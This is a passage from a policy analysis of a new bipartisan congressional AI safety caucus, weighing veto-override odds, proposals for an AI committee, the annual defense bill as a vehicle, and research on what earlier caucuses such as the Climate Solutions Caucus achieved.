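An override would need the votes of about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Even if all eight of the caucus's Republicans voted to override, the House would still be 20 to 22 votes short. It would therefore be much easier to write a bill that Trump might sign. He has asked Congress for a national standard that replaces state laws, so preemption is probably the main thing Democrats could offer him, though many of them would consider it too large a concession. A smaller bill, such as Moran's incident reporting bill, might avoid the dispute.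 That bill could give the government earlier warnings without changing what states require.

Past laws give some grounds for optimism. Solender points out that Congress tends to pass large bipartisan laws after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. Democrats had only 50 Senate seats then and needed ten Republicans to end debate, whereas now they need four. But President Biden wanted to sign those laws, so they are a better guide to the Senate vote than to what would happen afterward.

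### Whether Congress should have an AI committee

Several Democrats want to change the process. On the day the caucus launched, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He asked for a "day-one plan" for regulating AI and suggested a select committee, a special panel outside the standing committees. He also called for strong outside evaluation of models and proposed considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

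Van Hollen also backed a new AI committee. Senate Democrats elected Schumer majority leader over him on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). Twelve senators voted for Van Hollen (Lee, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, 2026). Two other Democrats had already asked for a select committee. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico requested one in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted one that would study jobs, children's safety, elections and energy use as well as national security, according to his office.

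Elissa Slotkin's proposal is the most ambitious. In a post on 7 December, Slotkin (2026) called for a joint committee of both parties and both chambers "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". Only the full House and Senate can pass laws, so she presumably means the committee could write bills and send them to both floors. Her model, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, could do that, and it could send both chambers the same bill, which removed much of the work of reconciling two texts.

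The proposals differ in how much they would need from Republicans:

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| House select committee (Lieu) | A House majority, so Democrats alone | House select committees often can't send bills to the floor |
| Senate select committee (Hickenlooper, Luján, Gallego) | The Senate, where opponents could demand 60 votes | Depends on the powers the Senate gives it |
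| Joint committee (Slotkin) | Both chambers | Existing committees would have to share their subjects |

Solender reports that Lieu privately pitched his version of an AI committee to Democratic leaders before the election. That version is the easiest to create, and the House's China committee is a recent precedent. The House set it up in January 2023, and it held its first hearing about seven weeks later. But an AI committee with the same limited powers would add hearings and staff without shortening the route to a law.

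The most practical objection to a new committee is that creating one would take time. It would have to find members, staff and office space, and existing chairs would probably fight to keep control of their subjects. If Congress spent the spring arguing over who should write the bill, it would miss Beyer's target. Hickenlooper tried to reassure the chairs by saying that a select committee could "complement" their work, which is easier to promise if the new committee can't write bills.

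The atomic energy committee also shows a longer-term risk. It was close to the industry and the agency it oversaw, and critics complained that it promoted nuclear power more than it questioned it. Congress abolished it in 1977. With a single AI committee, companies would have to win over one small group of lawmakers instead of several committees, as they do today. But the committee could hire specialists who would know when a company was misleading them.

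A new committee would partly compete with the caucus. It could have the staff and perhaps the subpoena power that the caucus lacks, and it would take over much of the incident response. But the original atomic energy committee had only 18 members. Most of the caucus's 29 members would not get a seat on a panel that size and would still need another way to learn what was going on.

### The annual defense bill

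Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than six decades. The bill sets policy for the military, but lawmakers often attach other measures because it will almost certainly become law. An AI provision in the bill would not need its own House vote or its own 60 votes in the Senate.

Congress has passed AI law as part of the annual defense bill before. The 2020 bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research. President Trump vetoed the bill that December for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans who would never override a veto of a separate AI bill might override a veto of the defense bill to protect military policy.

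It is probably too late to add a full safety law to this year's defense bill. Lawmakers are already trying to use that bill for AI. Jeffries's statement on Nvidia, listed by Hendrix and Jackson, also concerned export controls in the defense bill. But neither of the broad House bills had a settled text in early December, and negotiators are unlikely to add a long measure that its own sponsors are still changing. Trump could also block any bill he received after about 22 December by not signing it before the 119th Congress ends.

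The next defense bill is more promising. Whitesides, Harrigan, Jacobs and Khanna sit on the House Armed Services Committee, so if they keep their seats they could propose amendments during its markup. Measures with a clear link to national security would fit best:

- reports to the government about AI-enabled cyberattacks and stolen model weights
- classified testing of frontier models
- rules for the AI systems that the military buys

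Provisions on AI companies' liability or on state AI laws would be much harder to include in the defense bill. Leaders of other committees often object when the bill covers their subjects, and negotiators tend to drop whatever might delay it. In late 2025, for example, supporters of preempting state AI laws failed to attach preemption to that year's bill.

The defense bill also usually passes in December, so even a narrow AI measure attached to it would probably become law about six months after Beyer wants a broad one on the president's desk. The co-chairs could pursue both routes, starting with a separate bill in January and preparing its security provisions as amendments to the defense bill in case the Senate stalls again.

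## What earlier caucuses achieved

Political scientists have fairly good evidence that caucuses help members of Congress learn about a subject and get to know colleagues, but much weaker evidence that caucuses change which bills become law. That matters for the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose founders put legislation first among its tasks.

### Information and contacts

Susan Webb Hammond, in *Congressional Caucuses in National Policy Making*, counted more than 250 new caucuses over five Congresses. In a talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *Informal Congressional Caucuses & The Policy Process*, she sorted them into three types: groups within a party, groups with a shared policy interest, and "constituency caucuses", such as the Steel Caucus, whose members have an important industry in their districts. She found that all three concentrate on setting the agenda. They bring in outside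 information, spot new problems and work out what Congress might do about them before a committee takes up a bill. The new AI caucus belongs to the second type, and its plan for responding to incidents closely fits her description of agenda-setting.

Ringe, Victor and Carman (2013), in *Bridging the Information Gap*, used statistics and many interviews to study caucuses in Congress and similar groups in the European Parliament. They treat caucuses as a network in which joining the same caucus links two members, so information can pass between offices that no party or committee connects. In The Conversation's *Can Congress build bipartisanship through caucuses?*, Victor writes that caucuses give members of Congress new information about policy and help them form relationships they would not otherwise have. Outside interest groups supply much of the information and gain access to interested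 lawmakers in return, so Thomas Massie's worry about AI companies applies to caucuses in general.

Researchers disagree about who benefits most from caucuses. Hammond thought they mainly helped junior members and others without formal power. Victor and Ringe (2009), in *The Social Utility of Informal Institutions*, tested this using members' own lists of the caucuses they had joined, which covered 452 House caucuses in 2007. They found that party leaders, committee leaders and senior members had the most connections and the most central places in the network. Members with many connections don't necessarily benefit much from them, and the data cover only one year. The finding is still a concern for a caucus that promises a voice to members outside the main committees, because if Zoe Lofgren and Jay Obernolte do most of the talking, it will mostly amplify people Congress already listens to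 on AI.

### Votes and laws

Hammond said she was "delightfully surprised" to find that caucus membership had a statistically significant effect on floor votes. Later research suggests the effect is real but tiny. *Multiplex Legislative Networks and the Power of Caucuses to Alleviate Partisan Polarization* (Victor, Haptonstahl and Ringe, 2013) examined how often each pair of House members voted the same way between 1993 and 2010, adjusting for party, ideology, shared committees, past voting and several other factors. For each additional caucus two members shared, they cast about three more matching votes per 1,000. Belonging to the same party added about 41, roughly the same as sharing 14 caucuses.

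The caucuses may not have caused even those three votes. Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote an AI bill together months before they joined the same AI caucus, so their cooperation on it cannot be a result of joining. People who join a group already differ from those who don't, a problem known as self-selection. Researchers can adjust for party or ideology, which they can measure, but nobody has a good measure of how much a member worried about AI before joining. Victor and colleagues also acknowledge that cause could run both ways, since polarization may drive frustrated members into caucuses.

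The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested the effect of caucus briefings in an experiment. As an unpaid intern for a veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, chosen at random from 16 so that the legislators' existing interests could not explain the results. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer says that talking to 20 legislators persuaded about one to cosponsor a bill. At that rate, briefing all 29 members of the AI caucus would win one or two extra cosponsors. The number could be lower, because veterans' bills are much less controversial than AI bills.

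Zelizer also ran two experiments on group discussion, in a bipartisan caucus of new state legislators. Members offered to present bills, and he chose at random which ones the caucus would discuss. Lee-Whiting, Krashinsky and Roelofs (2023), in *Talking*, reanalyzed his data and confirmed the main results:

- Among legislators who attended the meetings, discussion raised the share who cosponsored a bill by about five percentage points.
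- The increase was about six points when the bill's sponsor came from the other party.
- Legislators from the other party who stayed away hardly changed their behavior.
- The bills that the caucus discussed were no more likely to pass, or to attract amendments, than the others.

The last result is weaker than it looks. *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, a summary of the study, explains that the experiments had too little statistical power to detect an effect on whether bills passed. Discussion may help bills a little, but nobody has shown that it does. The result on attendance is more useful to the AI caucus, because members who join but never come to a meeting probably won't be persuaded of anything.

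One bill in Zelizer's briefings shows how little goodwill can achieve by itself. Students training as military officers could lose a state scholarship early if they took extra classes, and the bill would have prevented that. Zelizer thought almost everyone would like it, but it failed because the state didn't want to spend perhaps half a million dollars. Both of the broad AI bills by caucus members would cost far more, and they have opponents.

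Research on Congress itself gives a more hopeful result about whom members listen to. Christian Fong, also interviewed by the Niskanen Center, studied members who joined a committee partway through a Congress, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. They already agreed on 73% of votes, so this removed a fair part of their remaining disagreement. Fong argues that lawmakers who don't understand a technical bill follow a trusted colleague who does. That explanation fits AI especially well, and Republicans who know little about AI may well look to Obernolte, a computer engineer.

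### What bipartisan cosponsors are worth

The best argument for a bipartisan caucus comes from research on cosponsorship rather than on caucuses. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) examined all public bills introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016. It scored each member on how far their bills got, from introduction to becoming law, with an average score of 1. It also calculated the share of each bill's cosponsors who came from the other party, then averaged those shares for each member. For a Republican with two bills, one with two Democrats among five cosponsors and the other with two among three, the shares would be 40% and 67%, for an average of 53%.

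In the House, when that share rose by 19 percentage points (one standard deviation), a member's score rose by about 0.08, or 8% of the average. In the Sen­ate, the score rose by about 0.06. These estimates come from comparing members with their own records in other Congresses, so they don't just reflect moderate or talented members doing well. The benefit was proportionally about the same for both parties and did not shrink as Congress became more polarized. It peaked when about half the cosponsors came from each party.

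If a Democrat in the AI caucus introduced a bill and the other 28 members all cosponsored it, eight of the cosponsors (29%) would be Republicans. The sponsor would need 12 more Republicans to reach an even split, which gives the co-chairs a reason to recruit outside the caucus. But the study measures a member's whole record, so it can't predict whether a single bill will pass. It also doesn't fully establish that attracting cosponsors from the other party causes more of a member's bills to pass, since a member who writes milder bills one year might both attract more of those cosponsors and pass more bills.

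In the same study, House members who chaired a committee scored about 2.8 points higher, more than 30 times the gain from the extra bipartisan support. Given the choice, the caucus should recruit the chair of Energy and Commerce rather than eight more Republicans.

Harbridge-Yong and colleagues also found that cosponsorship is reciprocal. When House members raised the share of their cosponsorships going to the other party's bills by ten percentage points, the other party's share of the cosponsors on their own bills rose by about three. Democrats who want Republican cosponsors for the SAFE AI Act could therefore start by cosponsoring Nathaniel Moran's incident reporting bill.

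Some members don't want to pass more laws. Harbridge-Yong pointed out in Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023) that conservatives who want to limit government can benefit from inaction. A Republican who thinks most AI rules would do harm gains little from advice on how to pass one.

### The Climate Solutions Caucus

The House Climate Solutions Caucus is probably the closest precedent for the new group, and not an encouraging one. Florida congressmen Carlos Curbelo, a Republican, and Ted Deutch, a Democrat, founded it in 2016 to look for bipartisan solutions to climate change. The advocacy group Citizens' Climate Lobby helped set it up and recruited members. They had to join in pairs, one Democrat and one Republican, a requirement that E&E News' *Remember the Climate Solutions Caucus?* calls the "Noah's Ark Rule".

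The rule was very effective at recruiting Republicans. The caucus grew from 12 members in January 2017 to 90 by the 2018 midterms. But the only requirement was party balance, so members could join without having supported any climate policy. Democrats needed a Republican partner to join, which gave them a reason not to question potential partners closely.

The caucus was tested on 19 July 2018, when the House passed a non-binding resolution declaring that a carbon tax would be "detrimental" to the US economy. The vote was 229 to 180, with two members voting present, according to the House Democratic Cloakroom's *Thursday, July 19, 2018 Daily Floor Review* (2018). Only four of the caucus's 43 Republicans (Curbelo, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, Mia Love of Utah and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen of Florida) voted against it, according to InsideClimate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes.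 Where Was the Climate Solutions Caucus?* Roll Call's *Most GOP Climate Caucus Members Back Anti-Carbon Tax Measure* (2018) gave the number as six, but that included two Republicans who were not in the caucus at the time. If 25 of the caucus's other Republicans had switched sides, the resolution would have failed.

Some members defended their votes by telling Roll Call that they opposed the generic tax described in the resolution, which did not rule out supporting a better one. Steve Valk of Citizens' Climate Lobby was franker. The resolution's sponsor was Steve Scalise, then the third-ranking House Republican, and Valk said a vote against him would be "a mark against them" when leaders handed out committee seats. His explanation is believable, but it also means that the caucus had given its members too little reason to resist that pressure.

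The caucus changed at least one mind. After the vote, Ros-Lehtinen said her opinion of carbon taxes had changed after she joined the caucus, though she wasn't ready to support Curbelo's carbon tax bill (Matthews, 2018, *6 Republicans join Dems in opposing carbon tax resolution*). She was retiring, so she had less to fear from party leaders. No Republican had opposed an identical resolution in 2016, so the six who did in 2018 were some progress.

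The caucus then lost many of its Republican members in the midterms. ThinkProgress' *Republican member of House climate caucus wants stricter membership rules* counted 13 who lost their seats, including Curbelo, and reported that retirements and defeats together would cut the Republican membership from 45 to 24. Physics Today's *New Congress will feature fresh science voices* also gives 13 defeats. The Carbon Tax Center's *Goodbye to the Climate Solutions Caucus* (2018) gives 15, but it was published the day after the election, when some close races were still undecided, so 13 is probably right. Of the four who had opposed the resolution, only Fitzpatrick returned.

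The caucus probably didn't cause these defeats. Republicans in competitive districts had the most to gain from a reputation for caring about the climate and were also the most likely to lose in a bad year. Roll Call's *Midterms Wash Away Nearly Half of Climate Caucus Republicans* (2018) reported that environmental groups had accused some of them of joining to improve their chances of re-election. The article also said the caucus had been unable to pass any climate legislation.

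The election also ended the caucus's equal split between the parties. Eos reported that it relaunched in June 2019 with almost twice as many Democrats as Republicans. According to the Daily Caller's *Dozens of House Republicans Team Up With Dems To Revive Group* (2023), the caucus then went more or less dormant until two new co-chairs revived it in July 2023.

| Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
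| January 2017 | 6 | 6 |
| November 2018 | 45 | 45 |
| June 2019 | 22 | 41 |
| July 2023 | 29 | 29 |

During the quiet years, in 2022, Congress passed its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

Like this group, the AI caucus covers one subject on which Republican leaders and President Trump resist regulation, and it asks nothing of members who join. One of its co-chairs, Don Beyer, also spoke for carbon pricing in the 2018 debate. But its founders have published no rule on party balance. Under the Noah's Ark Rule, it would have launched with 16 members, and 13 of its 21 Democrats would still be waiting for Republican partners.

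The caucus was probably right to do without the rule. Eight Republicans who chose to join may be worth more than 21 whom Democrats recruited in order to get in themselves. The eight also survived a very bad election for their party, so the caucus should keep them longer than Curbelo's group kept its Republicans. But the caucus could come to look like a Democratic group, which would make it harder to recruit more Republicans.

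Francis Rooney, the Florida Republican who became co-chair after Curbelo's defeat, wanted a different rule, requiring new members to have cast a certain number of pro-environment votes. An AI caucus would struggle to copy that in 2026 because the House has held so few votes on frontier AI. It could instead ask each new member to cosponsor one AI safety bill of their choice, which would at least exclude anyone who only wanted their name on the list.

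### The Problem Solvers Caucus

The Problem Solvers Caucus, founded in 2017, takes an official position on a bill only if 75% of its members agree, including a majority of the members from each party. Members are then supposed to vote together. The caucus lists the bills it has endorsed on its website, so anyone can compare its endorsements with its members' votes.

The Problem Solvers Caucus's best-known endorsement was of the 2021 infrastructure bill, which put about $550 billion of new money into roads, power lines, broadband and similar projects. The caucus then had 58 members, half from each party. The House passed the bill that November by 228 votes to 206. It would have failed without the 13 Republicans who voted for it, including Brian Fitzpatrick, the caucus's Republican co-chair. But at least 16 of the caucus's 29 Republicans did not vote for the bill, even though the caucus had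 endorsed it.

The endorsement rule didn't bind members very tightly. The bill passed anyway because the margin was small enough that it needed only a few members willing to vote against their party. It also had the support of President Biden and of the senators from both parties who had negotiated it.

The caucus has also used a small margin to change House rules. After the 2018 election, nine of its Democrats withheld their support for Nancy Pelosi as Speaker until she agreed to several changes, including a new way for bills with 290 cosponsors to reach the floor. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, then a co-chair of the Problem Solvers and now a founding member of the AI caucus, led the negotiations. He will find this hard to repeat in January, when the Democrats' majority will be far larger.

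The Problem Solvers' latest work on AI was more modest. In September 2026, only the group's co-chairs and AI working group wrote to Trump, arguing that the United States could protect its security, strengthen its lead in technology and set rules for AI all at once. They did not present the letter as an endorsement by the full caucus, which made it easier to send but gave the White House less reason to think that dozens of members would act on it. A letter to a president mainly puts requests on record, and they were requesting diplomacy, which Congress can't carry out itself.

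The new AI caucus shares the Problem Solvers' main ambition, which is to endorse bills that both parties can support and get them to a vote. It has published no rule for deciding which ones. The founders said that existing bills need support from both parties, but one Republican cosponsor could satisfy that, and they didn't say who decides. If the caucus adopted the Problem Solvers' thresholds with its launch membership, an endorsement would need:

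- at least 22 of the 29 members
- at least 11 of the 21 Democrats
- at least five of the eight Republicans

Four Republicans could then block any endorsement, and so could any eight members. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, so it would need four more Republicans from the caucus. A test this demanding might leave the caucus with only small bills to endorse, on incident reports or shutdown controls. But without a rule, the three co-chairs could announce support for a bill that half the members dislike, and House leaders would learn very little from the endorsement about how many votes it brings.

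Many caucuses avoid this problem by not taking positions on divisive subjects. Victor gives the example of the Congressional Caucus on Parkinson's Disease. It took no position on stem cell research, which might lead to treatments for the disease, because the subject would have split its members by party. Preemption of state laws could easily pose the same problem for the AI caucus. Both broad bills by its members have to address preemption, so if the caucus avoids the subject, it may end up taking no position on the bills that matter most.

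### The older AI caucus and the 2024 task force

In May 2017, Democrat John Delaney of Maryland and Republican Pete Olson of Texas founded the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. Delaney's wife, April McClain Delaney, now holds his old seat and is a founding member of the new AI caucus. Some co-chairs of the 2017 caucus have, as individual lawmakers, backed AI bills that became law. Olson and a later co-chair, California Democrat Jerry McNerney, were early cosponsors of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law as part of the defense bill that Congress passed in December 2020. McNerney also sponsored the AI in Government Act, which helps federal agencies use AI and became law in a large spending bill that month.

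Crediting the caucus with the first of these laws would be too generous. Its lead sponsor was Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Science Committee, and the committee's top Republican supported her. That fits what Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found about the power of chairs. Both laws also passed as parts of much larger bills. Neither required AI companies to do anything they didn't want to do, and imposing such requirements is the hard part of the new caucus's job.

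Without such a vehicle, a later bill, the CREATE AI Act, never reached a vote of the full House. The co-chairs of the older caucus introduced it with Beyer and Obernolte in 2023 to give university researchers access to expensive computing power. It had sponsors from both parties and little organized opposition, and the Science Committee approved it, but it lapsed in January 2025.

Party leaders had more reason to listen to the House task force of 2024 than to any caucus, because they had created it themselves. At least one of its more than 80 recommendations, to give victims of harmful AI-generated content better tools to protect themselves, clearly became law. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.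 The bill's sponsors had introduced it six months before the task force's report appeared, so the task force can claim to have supported the idea but not to have started it.

An exact count beyond that would be misleading, because many of the recommendations ask Congress to study, monitor or encourage something, and it's hard to say when a law has done that. The more specific ones are easier to track. For example, the task force wanted Congress to support federal work on AI standards, and Obernolte's bill to establish the standards office in law won committee approval only in June 2026, 18 months after the report. None of the recommendations has produced a law that requires frontier developers to test their models or report incidents.

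Part of the problem was that the task force ended when it delivered its report. Its members went back to their committees, and nobody was responsible for pursuing the recommendations. The leaders don't have to listen to the new caucus, but it can keep working as long as its members keep registering it. Eight of them helped write the 2024 recommendations. They could start by identifying the few that concern frontier safety and checking which already have a bill.
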